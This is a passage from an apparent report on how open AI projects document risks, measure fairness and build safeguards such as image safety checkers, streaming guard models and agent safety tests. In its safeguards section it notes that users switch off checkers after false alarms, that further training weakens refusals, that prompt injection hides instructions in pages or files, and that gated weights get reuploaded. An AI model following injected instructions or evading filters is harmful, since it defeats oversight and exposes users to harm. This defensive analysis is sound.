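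Some evidence suggests that developers write more about misuse when their models are more prone to it. Models that take several kinds of input, such as text and images, accounted for about 2% of the risks in Rao and colleagues' catalogue but 14% of those about malicious use.

The percentages also measure how much developers write about each subject, not how many of them mention it. If a card lists nine biases and one kind of misuse, only 10% of its statements are about misuse, even though its author thought of it. Across the dataset, 4% of the 37,401 statements, or about 1,500, are about misuse. If each came from a different card, around 15% of the 9,668 cards with risk content would mention misuse. The true share is probably lower because some cards will mention it more than once, but it could be well above 4%.

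Copied warnings make these numbers harder to interpret. Rao and colleagues say they counted duplicates in this comparison, so a warning that appears on 500 cards should count 500 times. Yet they report the same 44% and 37% for the two largest categories in their catalogue of 2,863 distinct risks. Either copying barely changed each category's share, or they used one set of percentages for both counts. If duplicates do count, the 4% partly reflects which warnings people copied.

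Finally, developers may address misuse in ways that the count doesn't include. Rao and colleagues told GPT-4o to separate risks from mitigations, and it could easily have classed a sentence like "Do not use this model to impersonate real people" as a mitigation. Other developers put their prohibitions in the licence, which was not part of the data.

The comparison shows that model cards contain little about misuse, and that some of what they contain is too vague to help. For example, the card for one text-to-video model led to the entry "outputs realistic faces", which might refer to fraud, political disinformation or fake pornography. Each of these calls for different precautions.

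The case that developers neglect privacy is somewhat stronger, even though the gap is smaller. Privacy and security made up 3% of developers' statements, compared with 8% of incidents and 12% of researchers' risks. Most of the privacy and security incidents involved leaks of sensitive information. Developers can't know how others will use their model, but they are better placed than anyone else to know whether they trained it on private data and whether it reproduces that data when prompted.

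### What ethics guidelines ask for and cards leave out

Another way to find gaps is to compare cards with ethics guidelines. Puhlfürß and colleagues compiled 43 requirements from 26 guidelines, three documentation frameworks, three earlier studies of model cards and ten actual cards. Five of the cards came from a group that the earlier studies had praised, and five from the models trending on Hugging Face in early 2025.

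The five praised cards together covered 13 of the 43 requirements, and the five trending cards covered 11. The ten cards together covered 15, even counting requirements that only one card covered. Every card described the quality of the training data, the tests or the results in some way, and almost all explained what the model was for. Four of the praised cards included advice for users on reducing risks, but none of the trending cards did.

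No card explained how the model reached its answers, or how a person could oversee or override them. The cards contained almost nothing on fairness beyond notes that the model might be biased. Developers did not describe how they had looked for bias in the data, during training or in the output. Puhlfürß and colleagues suggest that developers may see cards as marketing, and so concentrate on what their models do well.

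Ten cards is a very small sample, but Mamirov and colleagues found a similar pattern in 100 Hugging Face cards. Over 90% covered the model's design, its test metrics and the computing power it needed, while over 80% omitted interpretability, meaning how people can understand the model's decisions.

Covering 15 of 43 requirements is a little better than it sounds, because most of the guidelines were written for complete AI systems. Some of the requirements make little sense for a file of weights, such as explaining how the developer logs users' interactions or how users are told that they are dealing with an AI. Leaflet's volunteers could explain both for their own chatbot, but not for an app that a pharmacy builds from the downloaded weights. Leaving out the fairness requirements is harder to excuse, because anyone who trains a model can at least state whether they checked it for bias.

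### The case for short warnings

In 2024, the risk sections of cards with original risk text averaged about 760 characters, or roughly 120 words. Sections of this length can reasonably be defended against the criticism that they are too short.

The publisher of a general-purpose model can't test every use. People may ask the same language model to write poems, summarise medical records and translate court documents, in dozens of languages. A volunteer with one graphics card and a weekend can check only a tiny fraction of these uses. A short warning that the model may be wrong or biased is true and doesn't imply more testing than was done. A detailed risk section can be worse if it makes the testing seem more thorough than it was, as when someone fine-tunes Leaflet and copies its table of wrong doses without repeating the tests on the new model.

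This defence works better for some short warnings than for others. "This model can make mistakes" is true of every model, so it doesn't help anyone choose between them. "We tested this model only on English questions about adults" is also short and takes no extra testing to write. A Spanish-speaking parent asking about a child would learn from it that the model wasn't tested on questions like theirs, which only the publisher would know.

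## Fairness metrics and bias mitigation in project code

Warnings in model cards are most often about bias, but they rarely include an estimate of its size. Developers can measure bias with a fairness metric, a number that compares how a model treats different groups or similar individuals. If the disparity is too large, they can try to reduce it with a bias mitigation, a change to the data, the training or the outputs. Free code libraries offer dozens of metrics and mitigations. Few public projects use these libraries, and most of those that do are tutorials, coursework or research code.

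### Three ways to treat groups equally

Suppose a volunteer-run fund that makes small loans wants a model to predict which applicants will repay. It has records of 100 past borrowers from each of two groups, A and B. In group A, 60 people repaid on time, and in group B, 40 did.

The simplest comparison uses the two repayment rates, 0.60 and 0.40. The difference is 0.20, and the ratio is 0.40 / 0.60, or about 0.67. Equal rates would give a difference of 0 and a ratio of 1. US employment regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 in hiring as a sign of possible discrimination, and some fairness tools use the same threshold.

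Developers can compare a model's decisions in the same way, but they have to choose what "equal" means. In the formulas below, P stands for probability and the vertical bar means "given".

*Demographic parity* means that the model approves the same share of each group:

P(approved | group A) = P(approved | group B)

*Equalised odds* takes account of who would repay. The model must approve the same share of each group's repayers, and also the same share of each group's defaulters:

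P(approved | repays, group A) = P(approved | repays, group B)

P(approved | defaults, group A) = P(approved | defaults, group B)

A weaker version, *equal opportunity*, requires only the line about repayers.

*Predictive parity* concerns the people whom the model approves. The same share of them must go on to repay in each group:

P(repays | approved, group A) = P(repays | approved, group B)

Suppose the fund tests its model on 200 more people, with the same repayment rates as before. In both groups, the model approves 80% of the repayers and 20% of the defaulters.

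| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 60 | 40 |
| Would default | 40 | 60 |
| Repayers approved | 48 | 32 |
| Defaulters approved | 8 | 12 |
| Approval rate | 56% | 44% |
| Share of approved people who repay | 86% | 73% |

The model satisfies equalised odds but fails the other two tests. Better tuning won't make it pass all three. When the groups repay at different rates, a useful model with equalised odds can achieve predictive parity only if it never approves a defaulter, and even then it would approve a larger share of group A. The developers therefore have to decide which kind of equality matters most.

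The choice of fairness metric depends on why the groups differ. Das, Uddin and colleagues (2025), in *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software*, give the example of a university science course whose applicants come from two groups, one of which had better science teaching at school. Demographic parity would require the university to admit the same share of each group. Equalised odds would give qualified applicants the same chance regardless of group, but would not address the unequal teaching.

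All three metrics compare whole groups. *Individual fairness* metrics measure whether similar people get similar decisions, and *subgroup* metrics can reveal problems that a group average hides. For example, the university might admit the right share of one group but take nearly all of them from a single school.

### Changing the data, the training or the decisions

Developers can intervene before, during or after training. One method for use before training is *reweighing*, which makes some records count for more than others:

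weight = P(group) × P(outcome) / P(group and outcome)

The top of the fraction is the share of records that would have this group and outcome if group and outcome were unrelated, and the bottom is the actual share. Half of the fund's 200 borrowers are in group A and half of all borrowers repaid, so the expected share of group A repayers is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The actual share is 60 / 200 = 0.30, so each group A repayer's record gets a weight of 0.25 / 0.30, or about 0.83.

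| Records | Number | Expected share | Actual share | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, repaid | 60 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 50 |
| Group A, defaulted | 40 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 1.25 | 50 |
| Group B, repaid | 40 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 1.25 | 50 |
| Group B, defaulted | 60 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 50 |

After weighting, both groups have a repayment rate of 50 out of 100, so the difference is 0 and the ratio is 1. During training, a mistake about a group B repayer counts 1.5 times as much as a mistake about a group A repayer. The model can also use details such as income or postcode, so its decisions may still differ between the groups, and the developers need to measure again after training.

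The formula gives the same weights whether or not the original gap was unjust. If the fund's staff gave borrowers in group A more time before recording a default, the weights help correct a bias in the records. If people in group B defaulted more often because they had lower incomes, the weights hide a real difference, and the model may approve loans that leave people in debt.

Other methods change the records themselves. *Exploring the Landscape of Fairness Interventions in Software Engineering* (Mim, 2025) describes one, disparate impact removal, which adjusts the distribution of the data but keeps everyone's ranking within their own group. For example, the person with the highest income in group B would still rank first in that group after the adjustment.

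Developers can add fairness to a model's training objective. The *prejudice remover* does this by adding a penalty when predictions depend on a person's group. The developer sets the penalty's strength, and a stronger penalty usually reduces accuracy somewhat. In one credit-scoring repository that Das and colleagues examined, the developers tried eight strengths, from 1 to 150. *Adversarial debiasing* trains a second model to predict each person's group from the first model's decisions. The first model is trained to make accurate decisions while making the group as hard as possible to predict.

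After training, developers can change a model's decisions without changing the model. With *reject option classification*, they change only decisions near the cutoff. If the fund normally approved anyone with a predicted repayment chance above 50%, it might approve everyone in group B who scored between 45% and 55% and decline everyone in group A in that range. This works even for a commercial model that the fund can't retrain. But the fund would need to know each applicant's group, and in some places it would be illegal to treat two people with the same score differently because of their groups.

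### What Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360 supply

The two best-known libraries are AI Fairness 360, from IBM, and Fairlearn, which began at Microsoft and is now a community project. AI Fairness 360 has about 70 metrics. Das and colleagues list these mitigation methods for the two libraries:

| Stage | AI Fairness 360 | Fairlearn |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Reweighing, disparate impact remover, learning fair representations, optimised preprocessing | Correlation remover |
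| During training | Prejudice remover, adversarial debiasing, meta fair classifier, GerryFair classifier, exponentiated gradient, grid search | Exponentiated gradient, grid search |
| After training | Reject option classification, equalised odds, calibrated equalised odds | Equalised odds |

According to *Fairness Set and Forgotten* (Cannavale, Voria and colleagues, 2025), Fairlearn also has a form of adversarial debiasing. Exponentiated gradient, which both libraries have, repeatedly retrains the model with different weights on the records until the gap in a chosen metric falls within a set limit.

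Many smaller tools only measure bias. *Exploring Fairness Interventions in Open Source Projects* (Mim, Zohra and colleagues, 2025) examined 62 open-source fairness tools and found that 30 could detect bias but not reduce it.

### From 1,885 repositories to 204

On 20 March 2025, Das and colleagues searched GitHub for Python code that mentioned any of 13 fairness libraries and found 1,885 candidate repositories. Some mentioned a library only in a comment, some imported one but never used it, and others used an unrelated library with the same name. To remove these, the team parsed the code to see which functions each program called, then checked the results by hand. This left 204 repositories (10.8%).

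Of the 204, 144 (71%) used the libraries for learning and exploration, and most of these were tutorials on bias mitigation. Of the other 60 (29%), which dealt with real problems, 32 made predictions, for example about who should get credit or how long a patient would stay in hospital. Another 20 analysed data or models, and 8 helped people build or run models.

The split between learning projects and real-world applications is only rough, because two of the researchers' choices distort it in opposite directions. They removed real-world applications with a single contributor, which they classed as private, but kept tutorials with a single contributor. This lowers the share of real-world applications and leaves out those that a hobbyist might build alone. They also searched only Python files and not notebooks, which mix code with text and results. Teachers and students use notebooks a lot,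 so the search probably missed many learning projects.

Das and colleagues also examined at which stage the 204 repositories used the libraries. About 66% used them after labelling the data, 63% after preparing the model's features, and 43% after evaluating the model. Many used them at more than one stage. These figures are based on looser criteria than the count of 204, because the researchers searched for keywords in documentation and project descriptions as well as in code.

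Code can call a function from a fairness library for reasons unrelated to fairness. A repository called *Data-science-cool-stuff* imports a module from Fairness Indicators, one of the 13 libraries, and runs its function `convert_comments_data` on the training and validation files. This utility function prepares data, and Das and colleagues note that it has no effect on fairness. The repository still passed the filters because it imports a fairness library and calls one of its functions.

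A repository about the use of force by London's Metropolitan Police is an example of fuller use. Its developer set ethnicity as the attribute to check, trained a classifier, and computed several group fairness metrics for its predictions. The developer then reweighed the training data and measured it again. Das and colleagues class this as a real-world use, although the repository's name, CE888-7-SP, looks like a university module code.

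Among the 60 real-world repositories, 50 used what Das and colleagues call utility metrics, such as the number of false positives. Only 10 directly used a ready-made group metric. Developers can use false-positive counts to assess fairness only if they calculate them for each group and compare the results, so some of the 50 may never have compared groups. None of the 60 used a library's metrics for individuals or subgroups.

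When developers of these projects tried to reduce bias, they most often did so during training (45% of mitigation uses), and less often before training (38%) or after it (17%).

### What people ask the libraries' maintainers

Das and colleagues also collected 989 issues (reports or questions that anyone can post) and 3,223 comments from the libraries' own GitHub pages. They used software to group these 4,212 texts by vocabulary and then labelled the groups by hand, which gave ten topics.

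The largest topic, at 33%, was using datasets, including what to do when one causes an error. Requests for opinions made up 20%, and methods for preparing features 12%. Das and colleagues conclude that developers struggle to understand what fairness means in a particular context.

Their numbers only weakly support this conclusion. Their "requirement analysis" category, which accounted for 55% of discussions, covers datasets, opinions, and understanding the definition of fairness. Datasets and opinions made up about 53% of discussions, so only about 2% were questions about the definition. Some requests for opinions were about which metric to use, but others were about whether the library should depend on another package, which is a question for its maintainers. More than half of the discussions came from Fairlearn alone. People who don't know that they need a fairness metric are also unlikely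 to post a question about one, so the discussions can't show how well most developers understand the subject.

### Twenty applied projects

Cannavale and colleagues used a stricter definition of real use. In March 2025 they searched GitHub for seven fairness libraries, this time including notebooks, and found 1,096 candidate repositories, which they sorted by hand. About 25% contained code for reproducing a research paper, 24% were academic or educational, and 10% were fairness tools themselves. They couldn't classify another 18%, often because the README was missing or not in English.

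Only 31 repositories (2.8%) were projects that developed or applied a particular model. Cannavale and colleagues removed copies and projects that mentioned a library only in documentation, which left 20 projects with a total of 5,777 commits.

In the latest version of their code, these 20 projects called fairness functions 106 times. Of these calls, 99 measured bias and 7 were meant to reduce it. Counting calls exaggerates the imbalance a little, because a developer may compute five metrics to check one mitigation. But mitigation still looks uncommon when we count projects instead, since only four of the 20 had used it at any point.

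Projects may lack mitigation code for reasons other than neglect. If the metrics show only a small gap, the developers may have nothing to fix. They may also fix a large gap without a library. If Leaflet's volunteers added Spanish leaflets to the chatbot's training data, for example, Cannavale and colleagues' search would not detect it. Mim, Zohra and colleagues also cite research by Hort and colleagues that found mitigation ineffective in a significant number of cases.

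In *Fairness Set and Forgotten*, Cannavale and colleagues report that fairness metrics stayed in the code for a median of about 620 days, usually with few changes, while mitigation methods lasted about 140 days. They also found that mitigation arrived one to two years after the metrics. They interpret this as a sign that developers treat measurement as a one-off task and mitigation as an experiment.

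A typical project can't have kept its metrics for 620 days. According to the first and last commits that Cannavale and colleagues list, 17 of the 20 projects lasted less than six months, and only KServe, a platform for running models, lasted longer than 620 days. The figure may come mainly from KServe, or from combining dates across projects. A typical project can't have had the delay of one to two years either, since only three projects lasted long enough. Cannavale and colleagues counted code that nobody removed as lasting until the last commit they analysed, so some mitigation methods may seem short-lived only because their projects were. Developers removed two mitigation methods within a month of adding them, which is better evidence for the idea of short experiments.

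KServe also accounts for 1,771 of the 5,777 commits and has more than 4,000 stars, while none of the other 19 projects has more than two. Ten of the projects started and finished between September and December 2024, about the length of a university term, and two of those have the same course code, IE7374, in their names. Cannavale and colleagues tried to exclude coursework, but a good deal of it probably got through. If so, fewer than 20 independent applications use these libraries.

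The evidence that applied use is rare is much stronger than the evidence about how long it lasts. Two groups using different libraries and filters found only 60 and 20 applied repositories on all of GitHub. In its report for 2024, which Cannavale and colleagues cite, GitHub put the number of public AI projects at nearly 150,000.

### Most fairness tools are no longer maintained

A fairness library needs upkeep because a new version of Python or another library can stop it from installing or running. In *What Makes a Fairness Tool Project Sustainable in Open Source?*, Mim, Vares and colleagues (2025) found that 32.2% of open-source fairness tools were active, 62.7% were inactive, and 5.1% were archived, meaning their owners had made them read-only. They sorted the tools using a model trained on 1,003 other GitHub projects, based on signs such as commits, issues and proposed changes.

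The paper also reports that 53% of the tools became inactive within their first three years. This figure appears only in the abstract, and the results section doesn't show the calculation. The reported sample size also varies from 50 to 62 tools in different parts of the paper. The 53% is plausible, given that nearly two thirds of the tools were inactive, but it is less reliable than the overall split between active and inactive tools. Many of the active tools were only one to three years old, so some may still become inactive within their first three years.

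Mim, Zohra and colleagues found that 32% of 62 tools were still maintained as of 2024, and Mim's survey reports 20 of 62. These findings aren't independent, because all three papers have the same lead author and draw on much the same set of tools. They also describe the tools as of about 2024, and some will have changed status since.

Company backing seems to help keep tools active. In Mim, Vares and colleagues' sample, 43% of the tools came from industry, 40% from universities and 17% from individuals, and the industry tools had the steadiest activity. Academic and individual projects usually had fewer proposed changes and less regular updates. Active tools had about 14 more contributors on average than inactive ones. Inactive tools had more commits by their owners, which would fit the idea that a project stops when its one main author moves on, but this difference was not statistically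 significant.

An inactive tool can still be useful, since the formula for demographic parity won't change and a developer can install an old version of Python to run an old library. But a volunteer with little time is more likely to give up if the installation fails. Fairlearn, at least, had steady activity every year.

### Fairness results rarely appear in logs

A fairness metric computed once can't show whether a model becomes less fair later, for example because different people start to use it. To notice this, developers need to compute the metric regularly and keep the results. Programs often keep such records in a log.

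Foalem, Da Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Logging Requirement for Continuous Auditing of Responsible Machine Learning-based Applications*, checked whether projects log values for fairness, privacy and explainability. They searched GitHub for code that used any of 20 libraries for fairness, privacy, explainability or security. They excluded toy projects by requiring at least 50 commits and one star, which left 85 projects.

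The 85 projects called functions from these libraries 5,733 times. Privacy functions accounted for 89.3% of the calls and fairness functions for 2.1% (118 calls). Call counts make fairness look rarer than it was, because a few projects can make thousands of calls. Of the 85 projects, 47 used functions for explainability, 26 for privacy, 14 for fairness and 3 for security.

Foalem and colleagues then read a sample of 340 of the projects' 2,937 relevant log statements. Almost three quarters recorded only general information, such as debugging messages, and no metrics. Another 48 recorded training settings, 17 recorded performance measures such as accuracy, and 15 recorded the model's weights. The researchers couldn't classify the other 11. They found no statements that logged fairness, privacy or explainability values.

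This is good evidence that such logging is rare, but not that it never happens. Only about one in six of the projects used a fairness function, so most of the sampled statements probably came from projects with no fairness results to log. Developers can also save results elsewhere. Foalem and colleagues mention a credit-risk project that wrote its fairness metrics to a CSV file. An auditor could use that file as easily as a log if the project kept the old versions.

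The researchers also emailed 2,735 contributors to the projects and received 22 replies. All but one of the respondents agreed that logging for fairness is vital, yet none said they recorded or documented individual fairness metrics. One respondent gave an organisational reason for not logging them: "the top-down commitment is missing." People who answer a survey on responsible AI are probably more interested in the subject than those who ignore it, so the gap between belief and practice may not be typical.

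Fairness seems to come up even less outside these 85 projects. Foalem and colleagues read a random sample of 382 issues from a much larger set of machine-learning projects, and only seven of the issues were about fairness.

### What a search for libraries misses

All of these usage counts depend on finding the name of a known library in public code. Simple group metrics don't need one. If the loan fund keeps its decisions in a table called `loans`, with approvals recorded as 1 and refusals as 0, a single line of ordinary Python gives the approval rate for each group:

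`loans.groupby("group")["approved"].mean()`

Neither Das and colleagues nor Cannavale and colleagues would have counted a project whose developer measured demographic parity with hand-written code instead of a fairness library. Cannavale and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that some developers may prefer their own checks because they fit more easily into existing code. Hand-written metrics could be much more common than library calls, though mitigation methods such as adversarial debiasing are harder to write from scratch.

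Some bias testing is also done privately. A company may test a model using private code and customer data, then publish only the weights. An individual may run similar tests in a notebook and never upload it. Leaving out the code does not make the published model less fair, but it prevents others from checking the result or repeating the test on a derivative model.

Group fairness isn't relevant to many projects. A model that removes noise from photographs of galaxies makes no decisions about people, so its lack of fairness metrics isn't a failure. The number of projects that make or support decisions about people would therefore be a better denominator for judging neglect than the 150,000 public AI projects on GitHub, but none of these studies estimates it. Fairness metrics also appear in projects where group fairness may not be relevant. Five of Cannavale and colleagues' 20 projects forecast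 air quality, energy use or share prices. The metrics in those projects may compare places or periods instead of groups of people, or may have been part of an assignment.

The libraries also suit older kinds of model better than language models. Of the 62 tools that Mim, Zohra and colleagues examined, 52 supported classification, where a model picks from fixed answers such as "approve" or "decline". Only 10 supported language models or other language processing. A chatbot's answer to an open question has no obvious favourable outcome, so a developer has to define one before using the formulas above.

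Developers of language models often instead use bias benchmarks, which are standard sets of prompts with a way to score the answers. A typical test changes only the name or group in a question and checks whether the answer changes. Leaflet's volunteers could ask about the same headache 200 times, half with a typically male name and half with a typically female one, and count how often the chatbot recommends seeing a doctor. If it did so for 70 of the prompts with male names and 50 of those with female names, the difference in rates would be 0.20, as in the loan fund's records.

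Mim, Vares and colleagues found that activity rose sharply between 2023 and 2024 in two tools for this kind of testing: LangTest, which tests language models, and Microsoft's SafeNLP. Das, Cannavale, Foalem and their respective colleagues did not search for either tool, so their counts are weak evidence of how often open language-model projects test for bias.

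## Safety filters, guard models and safety tests

A project needs safeguards to stop a model from giving harmful answers, such as a filter that blocks them or a test that catches them before release, because measuring the model's bias does not prevent them. Good safeguards for open models are free to download, but whoever runs a model can leave them out. Projects test the ordinary code around a model far more often than they test how the model responds to a dangerous request or a hidden instruction.

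### Four places to put a safeguard

The volunteers behind Leaflet could try to prevent wrong doses for children in four places.

| Place | What the volunteers could do | Who controls it after release |
|---|---|---|
| In the weights | Train the model to decline questions about children's doses | Anyone with a copy, who can train it further |
| Around the model | Run a filter on the questions and answers | Whoever runs the application |
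| In the test suite | Ask 200 questions about children after every change | The maintainers of each copy of the code |
| On the download page | Make people agree to conditions, or add a content tag | The volunteers and Hugging Face, for that page only |

Unlike a filter, refusal training is part of the weights, so a pharmacy that downloads only the weights still gets it. But another developer can weaken it, sometimes by accident, by training the model further. Removing dangerous material from the data before a model first learns from it may prevent misuse more robustly. The second key update of the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites evidence for this, although it describes technical protections for open-weight models as immature overall. Only the organisation that trains the base model can remove this material, so Leaflet's volunteers would have to rely on someone else's choice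 of data.

### The image checker in Stable Diffusion

Stable Diffusion, an open-weight model that generates images from text, came out in 2022 with a separate safety checker. The checker's code is in Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for running image generators. The checker is meant to detect images that are "not safe for work" or otherwise inappropriate, according to *safety checker*, a blog post by tuananhbui89.

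The checker runs after the model has finished a picture. It first uses CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to turn the picture into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its content. The code in Hugging Face's *safety checker* then compares this list with 20 fixed embeddings, 17 for unsafe concepts and three for concepts that need "special care". It measures how close two embeddings are by their cosine similarity:

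similarity = (image · concept) / (length of image × length of concept)

A similarity of 1 means the two embeddings point in the same direction, and 0 means they have nothing in common. Each of the 17 unsafe concepts has its own threshold. If the picture's similarity to any concept exceeds that concept's threshold, the user gets a black image instead. Comments in Bumblebee's *safety checker*, a version for another programming language, describe the thresholds as hand-engineered.

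A match with a special-care concept lowers the other thresholds by 0.01 but does not itself blank the picture. For example, a picture that scores 0.195 against an unsafe concept with a threshold of 0.200 would normally pass. If it also matched a special-care concept, the threshold would drop to 0.190 and the checker would blank the picture.

Anyone can read this code and see how the checker decides, but the code doesn't name the concepts it looks for. They are stored as 20 embeddings, which are lists of numbers that come with the checker's weights. The checker may also miss harmful images that don't resemble anything unsafe for work, such as a fake photograph of a politician taking a bribe.

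The checker also blocks some harmless pictures. In a fast.ai forum thread, *Weird behavior with StableDiffusionSafetyChecker*, a user asked for a toy cat flying a plane, and the checker flagged one of the results. The user then switched the checker off. One complaint isn't enough to tell how often this happens, but a false alarm can lead someone to remove the safeguard from a project entirely.

Diffusers lets people run the model without the checker, but displays a warning that recommends keeping it on for public services. Boykis (2022) notes that the Stable Diffusion model people download to their own computers has no safety filter. On a hosted service, the host decides whether to use one. According to its *Safety checking* page, Replicate turns on a checker for people who use two families of image model through its website, including all fine-tuned versions. The company admits that the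 checker can be too restrictive. A host can therefore add a safeguard to derivative models whose makers provided none.

### A guard model that reads along

A *guard model* screens text in a similar way, but it has learned from examples what to block. It reads a question, an answer or both, and judges whether the text is safe. Several companies publish open guard models. IBM's Granite Guardian judges inputs and outputs against preset criteria, such as profanity and attempts to trick a model, or against criteria the developer writes. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard labels text as safe, controversial or unsafe. Mozilla.ai's documentation page *qwen3 guard* describes a setting that lets developers choose whether controversial text passes. If the software can't find a verdict in the guard's output, it treats the text as unsafe.

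Most guards wait for the complete answer, but chatbots usually show an answer while still writing it, so the user may read something harmful before the guard reacts. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) describes an open guard from the company Astroware AI that checks the answer as it appears. The guard has 0.8 billion parameters (learned numbers), which is small for a language model.

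HaloGuard's training data follows a written set of 46 policies, divided into 490 categories and 2,940 subcategories. Twenty-nine of the policies cover harmful content, and the other 17 cover ordinary requests that the guard should learn to let through. Harmful and harmless examples often share a subject, so the guard has to classify an answer by how specific and usable it is. A question about overdose thresholds, for example, may come from a nurse.

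The guard's input is the user's question and the answer so far. After each token, it outputs the probability that the answer has become unsafe. It raises an alarm if either of these conditions holds:

- the latest token's probability is at least 0.975
- the latest two tokens' probabilities are both at least 0.70

For example, probabilities of 0.10, 0.72, 0.40, 0.74 and 0.81 would trigger the alarm at the fifth token. The 0.72 has no effect because the next value is low. The first condition catches very short harmful answers, and the second catches answers that drift towards harm. The application then cuts off the answer, replaces the rest of it or sends it to a person for review.

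An early version of HaloGuard had mostly learned to judge the question rather than the answer. Lenin and Sangameswaran's team tested it on pairs of answers to the same question, one safe and one unsafe, and it classified both correctly in only 13.9% of the pairs. In its training data, 97.8% of the unsafe answers were harmful from the first token, so the model rarely needed the later tokens to classify them. The team retrained it on 106,043 new answers, including many that began harmlessly, and then averaged the weights of the old and new versions.

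### What the error rates mean

A guard can flag a safe text, which is a *false positive*, or let an unsafe one through, which is a *false negative*. Developers often combine two related measures. *Precision* is the share of flagged texts that really are unsafe, and *recall* is the share of unsafe texts that the guard flags. The *F1 score* is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

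HaloGuard's average F1 score on six English test sets rose from 72.8% to 83.6% after the second round of training, and the model produced 38% fewer false positives. Lenin and colleagues used results on these test sets to choose the alarm rule, which could have inflated the score, but the score was still 83.3% on the halves they held back. A separate version for 17 languages scored 83.1% on another test set.

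Many combinations of precision and recall give an F1 score of 83.6%. If the two were equal, the guard would miss about one unsafe answer in six, and about one in six of its alarms would be false. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for guard models, describes F1 as a "reliable indicator of safety judgment correctness", but a useless guard can also have a fairly high F1 score.

The model card for *GA Guard Thinking*, another open guard, includes an example from its developer's own test on very long inputs. A commercial guard from Amazon flagged every safe text and still had an F1 score of 0.695. Just over half of the inputs were unsafe, so flagging everything gave perfect recall and a precision of about 53%. A Google product wrongly flagged only 14% of the safe texts but had a lower F1 score of 0.560. GA Guard Thinking scored 0.893 and wrongly flagged 15%. A vendor's own test is weak evidence for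 ranking its competitors, but flagging everything would give the same F1 score on any test with the same share of unsafe inputs.

False positives matter even more in normal use, where unsafe answers are much rarer than in a test set. Suppose a guard catches 84% of unsafe answers and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. If a chatbot gives 10,000 answers and ten are unsafe, the guard will catch about eight of them and interrupt about 500 safe answers. So many false alarms may lead developers to switch the guard off, as the user with the toy cat did.

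A general guard might not help much with Leaflet's main problem either. An adult dose of paracetamol is harmless information in most conversations, so the guard would have to detect that the patient is four years old and that the dose is wrong for that age. Granite Guardian's custom criteria might work better, but the volunteers would still have to test them on their own questions.

### Few tests reach the model

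Tests could show whether such safeguards keep working as a project changes. The best evidence on how open projects test language models concerns *agents*, programs that let a model take actions such as searching the web or running commands.

Hasan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Testing Practices in Open Source AI Agent Frameworks*, examined 39 popular Python frameworks for building agents and 439 Python applications built with them. The frameworks contained 15,964 test functions and the applications contained 110,891, excluding tests copied from the frameworks. The researchers read random samples of 377 framework tests and 382 application tests and recorded what each one tested.

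| What the function tested | Frameworks | Applications |
|---|---|---|
| Tools, databases, parsers and similar parts | 29.7% | 39.2% |
| The language model | 4.8% | 5.0% |
| Prompts, the written instructions to the model | about 1% | about 1% |

These figures don't include a separate rate for safety tests. The researchers put guardrails in the same category as time limits, access controls and configuration files, and some model tests don't concern safety. Still, developers who never test their model or prompts are unlikely to notice if an update makes the model less safe.

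Testing in applications is probably worse than in the sample, which left out projects with little or no testing. Of the 1,144 applications that passed the earlier checks for size and activity, 705 (62%) had fewer than two test files. Ten repositories should also account for most of the sample, because they held about 70% of the applications' test functions and Hasan and colleagues sampled each repository in proportion to its number of tests.

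Developers have practical reasons to avoid testing the model. It may answer the same question differently each time, so a test that expects exact wording will sometimes fail even when the answer is acceptable. Developers can have a second model judge the answers, but Hasan and colleagues cite a cost of nearly $79 per 1,000 judgements with a top model. At that price, judging the answers to Leaflet's 200 questions would cost about $16 after every change. Smaller judge models cost less, and some checks don't need a judge. For example, the volunteers could search each answer for a number followed by "mg" and fail the test if they find one. About a fifth of the sampled application tests similarly checked whether an output contained a particular item.

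Volunteers could also adopt a published safety benchmark, but the code may be hard to use. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (2026) assessed 27 public repositories for language-model safety benchmarks, partly by having people try to run them, and found that the code and supporting material could be substantially improved.

### Permission checks are common, attack tests are rare

In *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*, Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026) counted safety tests directly. They searched the code, documentation and configuration files of 157 open agent projects for safeguards and tests. Each project had at least 100 GitHub stars in May 2026.

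| Kind of test | Projects with at least one |
|---|---|
| Ordinary software tests | 137 (87.3%) |
| Security or safety tests | 95 (60.5%) |
| Evaluations, benchmarks or simulated attacks | 78 (49.7%) |
| Tests with hidden instructions or other attacks on the model | 8 (5.1%) |

The 60.5% and Hasan and colleagues' low figures for model testing measure different things, so they don't contradict each other. A project with one safety test among a thousand ordinary ones counts fully towards the 60.5%. Many of these safety tests also check ordinary code rather than the model's behaviour. For example, browser-use, a tool that lets a model operate a web browser, has tests to check that it blocks forbidden websites and removes password fields from a page before passing it to the model. Such tests take few resources to run and give the same result every time. They are also valuable because a blocked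 website stays blocked whatever the model outputs.

The last row concerns attacks such as *prompt injection*, in which someone hides an instruction in a web page or file and the model follows it. The reviewers traced how outside text could influence a sensitive action in 45 projects, and 44 of them had no test for such attacks. Dai and colleagues used fixed rules to decide what counted as a test, so they may have missed some with unusual names or designs. Even if they missed half of them, only about one project in ten would have had any.

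Safeguards were more common than tests of this kind. Of the 148 projects whose agents could run commands on a computer, 137 (92.6%) had some form of approval or authorisation, and 103 (69.6%) could run commands in a *sandbox*, an isolated space where mistakes do less damage. The approval category includes login checks on a program's interface, so a person does not necessarily approve each command in all 137 projects. A project may also protect only some of the routes by which commands arrive. For example, it may ask for confirmation in the chat window but not when another program sends the same command.

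Dai and colleagues recorded whether a safeguard was present, not whether it worked, so their results are better evidence that certain protections are missing than that the others are effective. They also did not measure how often two reviewers agreed on a label. The projects they studied are fairly popular, so small hobby projects probably have safeguards less often.

### Gates and content tags

Safeguards on the download page work before anyone has a copy. An access gate on Hugging Face requires people to log in, agree to share their contact details and sometimes wait for approval. A gate can discourage casual misuse and give the publisher a record of who requested access. But many publishers approve requests automatically, which helps explain how Ye and Zhou's script gained access to more than a thousand restricted models. Anyone who gets access can also upload the weights to an ungated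 page, even if the licence forbids it.

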